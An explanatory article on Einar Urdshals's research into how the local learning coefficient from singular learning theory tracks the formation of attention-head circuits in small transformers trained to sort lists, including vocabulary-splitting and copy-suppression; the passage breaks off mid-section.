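# Einar Urdshals's 2024 fellowship project on singular learning theory and list-sorting transformers

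## The fellowship, its question and its tools

In the summer of 2024 Einar Urdshals, a physicist moving into AI safety research, studied how the internal structure of a very small neural network develops as it learns to sort lists of numbers. The network was a transformer, the type behind today's large language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (here numbers and a separator) and predicts the next one. Other researchers had already worked out how the trained network sorts. Urdshals wanted to know whether one quantity, computed repeatedly during training, would reflect the formation of the structure they had found.

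The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how simple or complex a trained solution is. It comes from singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. Researchers can estimate the LLC without knowing how a network works internally, which makes it appealing for networks that nobody understands. For the same reason, it needs checking on a network that somebody does understand, where researchers can see whether a fall in the LLC coincides with a visible change in the weights.

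### The fellowship and the people

The project began at the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, a summer programme for people early in their careers in AI safety and governance. ERA's *Our Fellows* lists Urdshals's project as "Singular Learning Theory analysis of algorithmic transformers". Algorithmic transformers are those that researchers train on a task with an exact procedure, such as sorting. The 2024 programme ran in Cambridge from 1 July to 23 August. Fellows were paid at a rate of £34,125 a year, lived at Emmanuel College, and worked with a mentor and research managers. Urdshals had just finished a doctorate at Chalmers in Sweden, with a thesis on how dark matter would scatter off electrons, *Dark matter electron interactions in detector materials* (2024). Urdshals had come to interpretability and agent foundations through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme.

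The project was not part of the fellowship that PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) ran in London that summer. The PIBBSS retrospective names twelve 2024 fellows, and Urdshals is not among them. The PIBBSS project on singular learning theory was by Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto, who worked on the mathematics of the theory. The programme of the PIBBSS symposium that September also lists no talk by Urdshals.

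Micurie and Urdshals (2024) posted the first results on the Alignment Forum on 22 August, one day before the fellowship ended, in *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*. Micurie is the forum name of Jasmina Urdshals, an independent researcher and the co-author throughout. For that post, Einar Urdshals ran all the experiments and made the figures, Jasmina Urdshals helped to analyse and interpret the results, and they wrote the text together. A short version, *Structure Development in List Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Nasufi, 2024), went to a NeurIPS workshop later that year; Nasufi is also Jasmina Urdshals.

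The full paper, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (Urdshals and Urdshals, 2025), followed in January 2025. In the acknowledgements, Urdshals and Urdshals thank Jesse Hoogland for supervision throughout and Rudolf Laine for mentorship in the initial stages. ERA paid for Einar Urdshals's work during the fellowship, and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which finances work on risks to humanity's future, paid for Jasmina Urdshals's. ERA also provided office space. According to the paper, ERA supported the first stages, and the Fund supported both authors for parts of the time after that.

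Hoogland's involvement explains much of the choice of tools. Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI* introduces Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet as founders of Timaeus, a research organisation where Urdshals later did research. Timaeus works on developmental interpretability, the study of a network's internal structure through the stages in which it forms during training. Earlier in 2024, Hoogland, Murfet and four colleagues had used the geometry of the loss to find such stages in small language models. Their paper, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, reports that the ability to use earlier text in a prompt to predict later text appears in discrete, interpretable steps.

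In AXRP's interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet said that transformers of about three million parameters go through four or five stages, and that the loss curve mostly does not show them. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that it shows them a little. Murfet agreed, but thought that nobody could reliably identify the stages from the curve alone. A language model of that size is still too complicated for anyone to list everything that changes inside it when the LLC moves, but the sorting network is small enough to come close to a complete list.

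### What the local learning coefficient measures

Training searches for a setting of the network's parameters with low loss, the average error on the task. In a neural network, the parameters can always move in some directions without changing what the network computes, which SLT calls degeneracy. Much of classical statistics instead assumes that every setting gives a different model, so that the best one is a single point at the bottom of a bowl. Some degeneracy is the same everywhere. For example, scaling one set of weights up and another down can cancel exactly. The more interesting degeneracy differs between kinds of solution, as Murfet explained to AXRP, and the LLC measures the amount of degeneracy near one particular setting.

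Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through a volume. Take a parameter setting w* at a local minimum of the loss, and allow the loss to rise above its value there by less than some small tolerance ε. The nearby settings that stay within the tolerance fill a region of parameter space with volume V(ε). As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the region, and it does so according to the law

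V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, the logarithm disappears and λ alone determines how fast the volume shrinks.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The settings within tolerance form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. Making ε a hundred times smaller makes the area a hundred times smaller, so λ = 1. If the excess loss is instead w₁², w₂ has no effect, and the settings within tolerance form a strip of width 2√ε that runs the whole length of the neighbourhood in the w₂ direction. Making ε a hundred times smaller narrows the strip only tenfold, so λ = 1/2. Both losses have the same number of parameters, but the strip has a much larger area than the disc at any small tolerance, which makes it the simpler solution in the sense of the theory.

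In cases like these the LLC is half the number of squares in the loss. In Murfet's example there are ten parameters. If the loss near the minimum is a sum of ten squares, the LLC is 5, and if it is a sum of only eight, leaving two parameters free, the LLC is 4. Some degenerate losses are not sums of squares. Lau and colleagues also give w₁²·w₂⁴, for which λ = 1/4, so making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the area only about threefold. Counting free parameters would not give this λ. The region is a cross, because moving along either axis leaves the loss unchanged but moving away from both at once raises it. The multiplicity m matters in cases such as w₁²·w₂², where λ is 1/2, as for the strip, but m is 2, so the area shrinks a little more slowly than the strip's.

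λ can also be interpreted in terms of information. Describing a region that fills a small fraction of the neighbourhood takes more bits than describing one that fills a large fraction, and Lau and colleagues show that λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. The disc needs one more bit for each halving, and the strip needs half a bit. A solution with a low LLC is simple in the sense that it takes less precision to specify, but a person might not find it simple to describe. Among other things, the sorting experiments could test whether these two kinds of simplicity go together in a real network.

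Why should learning have anything to do with this volume? In Bayesian statistics a learner spreads its belief over all parameter settings and shifts it as data arrive. The belief that ends up near w* depends on a quantity called the free energy, which for n data points is approximately

n · (loss at w*) + λ · log n

and regions with lower free energy receive more of the belief. Suppose that solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but an LLC higher by 10. After 1,000 data points B's advantage in loss is worth 10 and its extra complexity costs about 69, so A wins. After 100,000 the advantage is worth 1,000 and the cost is only about 115, and B wins. More data therefore favours the more accurate solution even when it is more complex. If the two have exactly the same loss, however, the one with the lower LLC wins at any amount of data. That last case matters for a network that already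 sorts every list correctly: the theory gives a reason for it to go on changing, towards something simpler, after its accuracy has stopped improving.

The theory describes belief that shifts as data points accumulate, but in practice a training algorithm moves a single parameter setting step by step toward lower loss. Murfet said on AXRP that applying the theory to this kind of training has no rigorous justification, and that one can only check whether networks behave as the analogy suggests.

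### Estimating it by sampling

Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lau and colleagues get at λ indirectly, by disturbing the parameters and recording how much the loss rises on average:

estimated LLC = nβ · ( E[loss near w*] − loss at w* )

E is the average over parameter settings w that a sampling program visits around w*. The program visits each setting with a probability proportional to exp(−nβ · loss(w) − (γ/2) · |w − w*|²), so settings with high loss or far from w* are rare. The number n is the amount of data used to compute each loss value. The factor β, called an inverse temperature in physics, is set to 1/log n, the value at which the average rise in loss gives the right coefficient as n grows. A smaller β would let the program reach settings with higher loss in the basin. The factor γ sets the strength of the pull back towards w*, without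 which the program could move into another basin and measure that one instead.

If we ignore the spring, the formula gives the right answers for the strip and the disc. For the strip, the excess loss is w₁², and the program draws w₁ from a bell curve with variance 1/(2nβ). The loss therefore rises on average by 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The free parameter w₂ adds nothing, whatever its value. For the disc, the excess loss is w₁² + w₂², and each square contributes 1/2, for a total of 1.

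With the spring restored, the count is less exact. A direction in which the excess loss is a·w² now contributes nβa/(2nβa + γ), which is close to 1/2 when a is large and close to zero when a is small. A strong spring therefore makes a gently sloping direction look like a flat one, and the estimate depends somewhat on γ. Urdshals and Urdshals scanned over the sampler's settings and chose a range in which the LLC hardly changed, which they admit is "not an exact science".

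The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. At each step it computes the slope of the loss on a small batch of data, moves a little downhill, adds the pull of the spring, and then adds random noise. Each step takes little compute because it doesn't go through the whole dataset. For the main two-head network, Urdshals and Urdshals set n to the batch size of 512, which makes nβ about 82, and set γ to 56. They ran four chains of samples, with 30,000 steps to settle and 30,000 more to average over. This gives the LLC at one moment in training, so plotting a curve means repeating the process at many moments.

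Furman and Lau (2024) tested the estimator's accuracy in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They used deep linear networks, which only multiply their input by one matrix after another. Mathematicians can calculate the true coefficient for these networks, and the estimates matched it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. On a small network with nonlinear steps, where the true value is unknown, the faster sampler agreed almost exactly with a slower one that uses all the data at once. These results are good evidence that the sampler works, but weaker evidence about transformers, because nobody at that time had calculated the true coefficient of any deep nonlinear network.

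There is also some evidence that the LLC reflects differences that the loss does not. When Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with higher learning rates or smaller batches, the LLC was lower and accuracy on new images was higher, even though most of the training losses had fallen to zero.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) accepts the LLC as a useful measure of complexity but calls its localising term (the spring) ad hoc, and offers a different volume estimate that does without the term and needs far fewer samples. A more basic difficulty for the sorting project is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, and a network in the middle of training is never quite at one. Urdshals and Urdshals therefore follow Lau and colleagues in relying only on whether the LLC is higher or lower at one stage than at another, not on any single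 value. That seems reasonable, but it means that a clear fall in the LLC is much more informative than the value it falls to.

### The sorting task

The network came from Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher who ran a series of monthly puzzles. In October 2023, *Mech Interp Challenge October: Deciphering the Sorted List Model* gave readers a trained transformer and invited them to reverse-engineer it completely and find lists it would sort incorrectly. The input is an unsorted list, then a separator token, SEP, then the same numbers in sorted order. The network has to predict each number in the sorted half from everything before it.

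Urdshals kept McDougall's design. The model has a single layer with two attention heads, which select earlier tokens and pass on information from them. It has none of the feed-forward blocks that ordinary transformers alternate with attention. In the standard version, each list holds ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The 51 possible numbers and the separator make a vocabulary of 52 tokens.

Urdshals and Urdshals illustrate the task with a shorter list, [8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8]. Three predictions count towards the loss. The correct prediction is 3 at SEP, 5 at the second 3, and 8 at the second 5. Predictions in the unsorted half don't count, because the numbers there are random.

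To see how a head solves this, one needs a way to read its weights. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that what a head does comes apart into two largely separate operations. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets how strongly the head at one token attends to each other token. The OV circuit (for output and value) sets how an attended token changes the prediction. For a head h, in the notation that Urdshals and Urdshals use,

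QK circuit = W_E · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · W_Eᵀ

OV circuit = W_E · W_V · W_O · W_U

where W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the head's own query, key, value and output matrices. The embedding W_E turns a token into a list of 96 numbers that the network can work with, and the unembedding W_U turns such a list back into a score for every token. Once multiplied out, each circuit is a table with 52 rows and 52 columns, one for each token, and a person can simply look at it. In a large language model the same table would have billions of entries.

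The multiplication also shows some of the degeneracy that SLT is about. Doubling every entry of W_Q and halving every entry of W_K leaves the QK circuit unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues justify the separation with a thought experiment. Run the network once and write down how much each token attends to each other one, which depends only on the QK circuit. Then run it again with those amounts frozen. The output is now a simple linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuit determines what the head contributes to it. (This ignores layer normalisation, a rescaling step that the sorting network does include, and it is one reason why the reading of the circuits is approximate.)

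At the 3 after the separator, the head can attend to 8, 3, 5, SEP and the current 3 itself. In the QK table, the row for 3 has its highest values just to the right of the diagonal, at the numbers slightly larger than 3, and the values fall off further to the right. So 5 gets a high score, 8 gets a lower one, and 3 and SEP get very low ones. The softmax function turns these scores into shares that add up to one. If the scores were, for example, 6 for the 5, 2 for the 8 and −4 for each of the rest, the 5 would get about 98 per cent of the attention and the 8 about 2 per cent. The OV table has large positive values along its diagonal, so attending to a number raises that number's score in the prediction, and the network outputs 5. At the next step the current token is 5, the only larger number in the list is 8, and the network outputs 8. At the separator there is no current number to compare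 with, and the head attends to the smallest number in the list.

The head can work without distinguishing which half of the sequence a number is in. The sorted half up to the current token contains only the current number and smaller ones, so any larger number is from the unsorted half, and the smallest of these is always the correct next number.

The real circuits are messier. When three numbers lie close together, the head at the lowest often attends to the highest of the three instead of the middle one. This should cause a mistake, but the OV circuit usually prevents it. An attended number also raises the scores of numbers slightly below it and lowers the scores of numbers slightly above it, so attention to the highest number raises the middle number's score, which still ends up the largest. Anyone who looked only at the attention pattern would wrongly conclude that the network had failed.

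A single head could do all of this alone, but the network has two. McDougall found that in the trained model the numbers were split between the heads, with one handling roughly 28 to 37 and the other most of the rest. McDougall's puzzle concerned only the finished network, so it did not address when in training this split develops or whether the LLC changes when it does.

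## The fellowship experiments on one and two attention heads

For the forum post of 22 August 2024, Micurie and Urdshals trained McDougall's sorting network from scratch. They computed the LLC throughout training and made pictures of the QK and OV circuits. Each token passes through the network as a list of 96 values, called the residual stream, and each head works in a smaller space of 48 dimensions.

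Each circuit is a table with 52 rows, but the smaller space limits its rank (the number of independent patterns needed to build all the rows) to at most 48. Micurie and Urdshals added up the ranks of all the circuits as a second measure of complexity. This sum, which the later paper calls the circuit rank, starts at 96 for a network with one head and at 192 for a network with two.

### One head

The network with one head sorted with 100 per cent accuracy by about step 100. With the settings Urdshals and Urdshals give in the paper, 512 lists per step from a training set of 150,000, it had seen about 51,000 lists by then. There are almost 13 billion ways to choose ten numbers from 51, so the network must have learned a procedure instead of memorising lists. It was expected that one head would be enough, because Bagiński and Kolly had trained similar networks for *One Attention Head Is All You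 Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists* (2023). They found that the attention pattern was clearest with one head and that networks with more heads learned more complex algorithms.

Around step 1,000 the LLC fell while the accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The circuit rank also fell, and stripes parallel to the diagonal appeared in the OV circuit, where the off-diagonal entries had been noisy at the peak of the LLC. Along a stripe, the effect of attending to one number on the score of another depends only on the difference between them. For example, attending to 20 might lower the score of 22 by as much as attending to 30 lowers the score of 32. Micurie and Urdshals speculate that the stripes are simpler than the noise, which makes sense because one value describes a whole stripe, while describing the noise takes a separate value for every entry.

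To follow the stripes through training, they defined a measure of translational symmetry. If sorting depends only on how far apart two numbers are, the circuits should look the same after a shift of one row and one column. For each entry W(i, j) of a circuit, the measure takes

|W(i, j) − ½(W(i−1, j+1) + W(i+1, j−1))| − |W(i, j) − ½(W(i−1, j−1) + W(i+1, j+1))|

and adds up the results over the table, leaving out the edges and scaling by the average entry. Take the entry in row 20 and column 22. The second term compares it with the entries for 19 and 21 and for 21 and 23, which are also pairs of numbers two apart, so with perfect stripes this term is zero. The first term compares it with the entries for 19 and 23 and for 21 and 21, where the distances are four and zero, so with sharp stripes this term is large. A table with the same value everywhere scores zero on both terms. In the one-head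 run the measure rose for most of training, even after the LLC and the circuit rank had settled.

A commenter on the post doubted that this was a meaningful test, because the embeddings of the numbers have no built-in order and it was unclear what a "difference" between two numbers would correspond to inside the QK circuit. Urdshals replied that when a network compares two numbers to sort them, only the difference between them should matter, so the circuits should have the symmetry everywhere except near the smallest and largest numbers. Urdshals agreed that the formula was "somewhat arbitrary" and that using a standard deviation along the diagonals instead would probably have given much the same result.

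The reply seems right to me, but the commenter's point also makes the stripes more interesting. The rows and columns are in numerical order only because the researchers arranged them that way. Nothing in the architecture makes the entries for 20 and 22 resemble those for 30 and 32, so the network must have learned the resemblance from the lists.

### Two heads

The network with two heads developed in a similar way at first. As its LLC began to fall, again around step 1,000, the heads divided the vocabulary between them. In the OV circuits, each head kept a strong diagonal only for certain contiguous ranges of numbers, and the ranges alternated between the heads almost periodically. The later paper calls this vocabulary-splitting. The QK circuits changed only slightly at this point. Long after the LLC had levelled off, they sharpened into triangular regions, a change Micurie and Urdshals call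 crystallisation.

They also measured how much the two heads duplicate each other. For two circuits A and B of the same kind, the head overlap is

overlap = 1 − Σ|A − B| / Σ(|A| + |B|)

where the sums run over all entries. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only four numbers and that the diagonals are the only entries that matter. If both heads copy all four numbers equally strongly, the overlap is 1. If one copies the first three and the other copies the last three, it is 2/3, and if each copies a different pair, it is 0. For the two-head network, Micurie and Urdshals averaged the overlap of the QK circuits with that of the OV circuits. It was highest when the LLC was at its peak, and the two fell together.

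The overlap can also be low when the heads have not divided the vocabulary. It is 0 for two exactly opposite circuits, because A − B is then as large as the two circuits combined, and it is also 0 when one circuit is blank. Two circuits of unrelated random noise score about 0.3. The measure is therefore useful next to a picture of the circuits but would be misleading on its own.

### Removing layer normalisation and weight decay

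Micurie and Urdshals next checked whether the pattern held when they changed the training setup. The table shows the results of removing weight decay (which shrinks the parameters towards zero at every step), layer normalisation (the rescaling step) or both from the two-head network. Some of the step numbers are from Urdshals and Urdshals.

| Two-head network | Sorting | When the LLC falls | Circuit rank | Highest symmetry |
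|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% accuracy | From about step 1,000 | Falls as the heads split | About 1.75 |
| No layer normalisation | About 90% accuracy after 60,000 steps | Steps 27,000 to 60,000 | Falls steeply near step 100 | About 1.25 |
| No weight decay | Sorts by step 133 | Steps 1,985 to 10,066 | Constant | About 0.8 |
| Neither | 100% accuracy | From just before step 400 to step 10,000 | Constant | About 0.35 |

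Without layer normalisation, the circuit rank collapsed near step 100, and the circuits took on a smooth dipole pattern, with one positive and one negative pole. They looked far less noisy than the network's finished solution, but the network could not yet sort. Urdshals and Urdshals put its accuracy then at only 20 per cent. The LLC didn't start to fall until about step 27,000, when the heads were beginning to specialise and the sorting was improving. Relying on the rank would have dated the simplification far too early. This is the best evidence in the post that the LLC is more informative than a simple property of the weight matrices.

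The overlap in this run was lower than in the standard network. One head handled most of the vocabulary, which is enough by itself to lower the overlap, so the drop does not necessarily mean a cleaner division of labour.

Weight decay can't fully explain the simplification late in training, even though it favours small weights whether or not they help with sorting. In the run without it, the LLC still fell substantially, and the heads still divided the vocabulary, although less cleanly and mainly for numbers below 20. The circuit rank did not change in this run, probably because it counts every independent pattern, however faint, and without weight decay nothing shrinks the faint ones to zero. Micurie and Urdshals note that even without weight decay, Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters, exerts some implicit pressure towards simplicity.

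The network without layer normalisation or weight decay had the noisiest circuits of the four, and its overlap stayed at about 0.6. Its LLC fell slowly, then rose slightly until the end of training. It reached 100 per cent accuracy, unlike the network that had lost only layer normalisation. In the post, Micurie and Urdshals say they don't understand why. In the paper, Urdshals and Urdshals speculate that weight decay, without layer normalisation to counter it, pushes the circuits into the dipole pattern before they can learn to sort.

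### Noisy lists and extra heads

In another run, Micurie and Urdshals added mistakes to the training data. They went through each sorted list and swapped neighbouring numbers with a probability of 40 per cent divided by the difference between them. So 7 and 8 changed places 40 per cent of the time, and 7 and 12 only 8 per cent. Since the correct order was always more likely, the best strategy was presumably still to sort, but with less confidence.

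In this run, one head developed much of the usual copying pattern, and the other head's OV circuit came to look like the negative of that pattern. Micurie and Urdshals call the second head an "anti-state". The heads did not divide the vocabulary. The LLC did not fall, even though the circuits became more orderly after about 2,400 steps, with their rank falling and their symmetry rising. Micurie and Urdshals suggest that the measures may not match because the rank and symmetry are calculated as if the QK and OV circuits were independent, which they are not. An entry in the QK circuit might matter a great deal or not at all, depending on what the OV circuit does with the number. They could not explain the QK circuits in this run, which looked nothing like those of the standard network.

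The same kind of opposing head appeared on clean data when there were more than two heads. In the three-head model, the heads split the vocabulary between them at the peak of the LLC, and the third had the smallest share. As the LLC fell, the second head took over that share, leaving two heads that worked much like the standard pair. The third became an anti-state, with an OV circuit roughly proportional to the negative of the sum of the other two heads' OV circuits. According to Urdshals and Urdshals, that last change came around step 5,859 and did not show in the LLC. The only measure that changed was the loss on lists with numbers closer together than in the training data.

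With four heads, one head turned into an anti-state around step 5,000, and this time the LLC dropped sharply. Two others split the vocabulary between them. The fourth overlapped with one of those two for a long time. Around step 100,000 it settled into a solution very similar to the one-head solution, copying the whole range by itself, and the LLC fell again, slightly. According to the paper, the two heads that had split the vocabulary were making only minor adjustments by then.

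### Whether splitting explains the fall in the LLC

Micurie and Urdshals find it intuitive that dividing the vocabulary causes the LLC to fall, since each head then handles fewer numbers, but they say they have no conclusive evidence for this.

The volume picture behind the LLC makes this intuition more precise. If one head copies none of the numbers in the twenties, how it divides its attention between 22 and 25 has no effect on the prediction, so the parameters that control this division are free to vary, like the second parameter in the strip example. If both heads copy the twenties, both sets of attention scores have to be right. Splitting should therefore leave more directions in which the parameters can move without raising the loss, and so lower the LLC. The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how much of the observed fall in the LLC comes from this effect.

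The one-head network is the main reason for doubt, because its LLC also fell at about the same step even though it has no second head to divide the work with. Micurie and Urdshals describe the fall as somewhat weaker than with two heads, and in the paper it is described as "slight". They suggest that it could reflect a less noisy solution, but admit that this doesn't fit well with their other interpretations. If reducing noise can lower the LLC with one head, it could also explain part of the fall with two, where the circuit rank dropped as well. Separating the two causes would take an intervention that Micurie and Urdshals did not run, such as training two heads with a penalty that keeps them from dividing the work while the noise clears.

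The size of the fall is also inconclusive. Micurie and Urdshals report that it was not proportional to how far the heads had specialised. For instance, the network without weight decay split weakly but had a large fall. I would give this little weight, because the estimates are hard to compare between networks. In the paper, the strength of the pull that keeps the sampler near the trained parameters was 32 for the one-head network and 56 for the standard two-head one. The factor nβ was about 82 for most networks, but 26 for the one without layer normalisation and 30 for the one without either. These settings could partly explain a difference between two falls.

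The noisy run fits the explanation, because the heads did not split the vocabulary and the LLC did not fall. But the noise also changed the loss from which the LLC is computed, so this is not a clean control. The four-head run fits less well, because its last small fall in the LLC came as one head took over the whole vocabulary, which is closer to the opposite of splitting. In the standard network, the crystallisation was visible in the QK circuits but left the LLC unchanged. This need not be a failure of the measure, because the circuits can change their appearance without changing the LLC if the parameters drift along a flat valley of equally good and equally simple solutions.

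The LLC does not fall in every network that trains for long enough after mastering its task. Micurie and Urdshals give a counterexample from a different puzzle, McDougall's *Mech Interp Challenge November* (2023), in which the network reads a sequence of integers and classifies the running total at each position as negative, zero or positive. For 0, +1, −3, +2 the totals are 0, 1, −2 and 0, so the right answers are zero, positive, negative, zero. The LLC of this network rose and levelled off as accuracy reached 100 per cent, and its circuits developed directly into their final form, with no later simplification. The comparison can't identify why the LLC falls in the sorting network, because McDougall's network has a single head and a feed-forward block, and differs from the sorter in too many ways at once.

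In these runs, a fall in the LLC usually came with some visible simplification of the circuits, often the division of the vocabulary, but some visible changes came with no fall. Chance is hard to rule out for the less regular cases. Urdshals and Urdshals later trained the standard two-head network with three random seeds and found that the number of regions varied by at most one while the other results held, but they did not check systematically how much the seed matters. The earlier work on stages in small language models likewise did not establish that changes occurring together were causally related. In its published version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), Hoogland and colleagues call their findings only "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development.

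The commenter who questioned the symmetry measure also asked for more controls. One was to train on randomly ordered outputs, where the network should learn nothing and presumably should not reach a high LLC. Another was to replace some of the numbers in the output but keep the order intact, so that a structured solution would still help even with a lot of noise. Urdshals wanted to vary the amount of noise, but had no strong intuition about what the loss would look like for a network trained on random lists. The commenter had also asked for the code, which would have answered several of these questions. Urdshals replied that it was not public and that he would release it after a few more projects that used it. The 2025 paper drops both the symmetry and the overlap measure, and relies on the loss, the LLC and the circuit rank.

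### What sets the number of regions

In the standard network, each head handles a few separate ranges of numbers. To find out what determines the number of ranges, Micurie and Urdshals first increased the vocabulary from 52 tokens to 202 while keeping the lists at ten numbers. The number of ranges stayed the same, and each range became wider.

They then returned to the vocabulary of 52 and doubled the length of the lists to 20. The heads divided the numbers into more, smaller regions, again in a roughly periodic pattern, and the LLC behaved much as it had in the standard run. The range of possible numbers had not changed, but the numbers within each list were closer together.

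## The 2025 paper on how training data shapes the heads

Doubling the length of the lists had brought neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists closer together, and Urdshals and Urdshals came to suspect that this closeness determined how the heads divided the work. The full paper's main new claim is that the average gap between neighbours and how much the gaps vary strongly influence which roles the heads take on.

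Urdshals and Urdshals had a poster of the short version at a NeurIPS workshop, Scientific Methods for Understanding Neural Networks, on 15 December 2024. The same paper went to a second workshop there, NeurReps. Its abstract covers the stages of training and the effects of changing the training settings and architecture, but does not mention the gaps.

The full paper followed as a preprint on 30 January 2025. In it, Urdshals and Urdshals thank the reviewers of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) for suggesting additional experiments, so they had evidently submitted it there. TMLR does not appear to have published it. The paper is missing from ML Anthology's list of the journal's 2025 papers and, as of February 2026, from dblp's *Transactions on Machine Learning Research, Volume 2026* (2026). The publication list *Einar Urdshals* includes it only as a preprint. It is unclear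 whether the paper was rejected or withdrawn.

### Wide gaps and narrow gaps

A gap, δ, is the difference between one number in a sorted list and the next. The list 3, 5, 8 has gaps of 2 and 3. The mean gap, δ̄, is the average of all the gaps in the training lists. In the standard lists of ten numbers it is about 4.7, so the largest number in a list is typically about 42 above the smallest.

To narrow the gaps without changing the list length or vocabulary, Urdshals and Urdshals repeatedly removed lists with wide gaps until the mean gap fell to 2.2. The numbers in a typical remaining list all lie within about 20 of each other. They then trained one two-head network on each dataset and measured each network's loss on both kinds of list throughout training.

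For about the first hundred steps, the two networks developed in the same way. The loss fell steeply on both kinds of list, the LLC rose, and diagonals began to form in the OV circuits. Then the loss and the LLC levelled off while the heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. When the circuit rank began to drop, the heads split the vocabulary, and the LLC fell too. During the split, each network's loss decreased further on the kind of list it was trained on but not on the other kind.

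The two networks then diverged. In the network with wide gaps, the LLC fell moderately and then settled, and the split lasted until the end of training. The network with narrow gaps divided the vocabulary into more regions. The regions that head 1 copied kept shrinking, the LLC kept falling, and the loss on wide-gap lists rose. Once head 1's regions could shrink no further, the LLC reached its minimum and head 2 took over copying for the whole vocabulary. Head 1 developed a negative diagonal over the same range, so it lowered the score of any number it attended to. Such a head is called an anti-state in the forum post. In the paper, the arrangement is called copy-suppression, after a similar mechanism in the language model GPT-2.

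Urdshals and Urdshals use both the curves and the circuits to place the boundaries between these stages. Hoogland and colleagues had used only the curves, placing the boundaries at their peaks and troughs. That method would have missed the period in which the heads overlap.

Urdshals and Urdshals also switched the data after training. When they trained the wide-gap network further on narrow-gap lists, it moved from splitting to copy-suppression, but when they trained the narrow-gap network further on wide-gap lists, it stayed in copy-suppression. So a network trained on wide-gap lists can end up in either arrangement, depending on what it trained on before.

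They give two reasons why copy-suppression is hard to leave. One is that it has a considerably lower LLC, which means a broader basin in the loss. The comparison is weak because they computed each network's LLC on its own kind of list. Neither LLC measures how broad the copy-suppressing network's basin is in the loss on wide-gap lists, which is the relevant loss once training has switched to those lists.

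The sampler's settings also differed. For the narrow-gap network, the sampler had only 5,000 steps to settle, instead of 30,000, and an estimate is too low if the sampler hasn't finished spreading out. This could help explain why that network had the lower estimate. The pull towards the trained parameters was also weaker for that network, with γ at 32 instead of 56, but this alone can't explain the result, because a weaker pull tends to raise the estimate.

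The other reason does not depend on the LLC. A split can turn into copy-suppression gradually, as one head's regions shrink and the other head takes them over. Urdshals and Urdshals think there is no similarly smooth path from copy-suppression back to a split.

### The spread of the gaps

The two datasets differ in the variance of their gaps as well as the mean. The variance, which measures how far the gaps spread around the mean, is 14.7 in the standard data and 2.2 in the narrow-gap data. Either difference could cause copy-suppression.

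To separate them, Urdshals and Urdshals built each list from nine gaps drawn at random from an allowed range, such as 2 to 12. They added up the gaps one by one to get ten numbers, discarded the list if it did not fit between 0 and 50, and otherwise shifted it to a random starting point. Widening the allowed range from 2–9 to 2–27 raised the variance from 4.9 to 11.0 but the mean only from 5.0 to 5.2.

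Altogether they trained two-head networks on 35 datasets. The table gives the gap variance at which each arrangement appeared, for three of the ways of making the lists. In one-head sorting, one head does all the sorting, and the other head's circuits are orders of magnitude weaker.

| Training lists | Mean gap | One-head sorting | Copy-suppression | Vocabulary-splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, wide-gap lists removed | 2.0–3.3 | 1.6 | 2.2–2.7 | 3.9–6.3 |
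| Ten numbers, gaps from a chosen range | 4.0–5.2 | 2.0–6.8 | 7.6–10.5 | 10.8–11.0 |
| 13 to 25 numbers drawn at random | 2.0–3.7 | 1.9–2.3 | None | 2.6–8.7 |

The second row is the best evidence that the variance matters, because the mean, the list length and the vocabulary hardly change across most of it. As the variance rises, the result goes from one working head to copy-suppression to splitting. A small mean gap is not enough to produce copy-suppression, since the network trained on lists of 20 numbers, which have a mean gap of only 2.5, split the vocabulary and stayed that way.

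Urdshals and Urdshals explain the order through weight decay. When all the gaps are similar, the task is easier and a second head adds little, so weight decay shrinks the weaker head. A head needs a certain strength to dominate even a small range of numbers. Below that strength, it can still make small adjustments to the stronger head's effect over the whole vocabulary, which is what a copy-suppressing head does. When the gaps are even more uniform, these adjustments also help too little to offset weight decay, and the head shrinks almost to nothing.

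One check supports this account. Urdshals and Urdshals first classified the networks by looking at the circuits, without consulting the size of the weights. They then calculated the weaker head's share of the total weight, and the three arrangements fell into separate ranges, so the categories are probably more than an impression from the pictures. The account also implies that changing the strength of weight decay should move the boundaries, which they expect but did not test.

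The boundaries are also less exact than they look in the table. The arrangement changes from copy-suppression to splitting somewhere between variances of 10.5 and 10.8. On some datasets, different random seeds led to different arrangements, and for those datasets the table shows the most common one.

Even together, the mean and variance don't determine the outcome. With a mean of 2.2 in both cases, ten-number lists with a variance of 2.2 led to copy-suppression, while 23-number lists with a variance of 2.3 led to one-head sorting. Urdshals and Urdshals point out that datasets made in different ways can have the same mean but differently shaped distributions. List length might also matter in itself.

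### Why smaller gaps lead to smaller regions

When a network splits its vocabulary, the mean gap appears to set the size of the regions because of how a head chooses between two candidates. Suppose the current number is 10 and the next two in the list are 12 and 15. The head has to attend more to 12 than to 15. If its attention scores fall steadily along the row for 10, the two scores differ by the slope times 3, the distance between 12 and 15.

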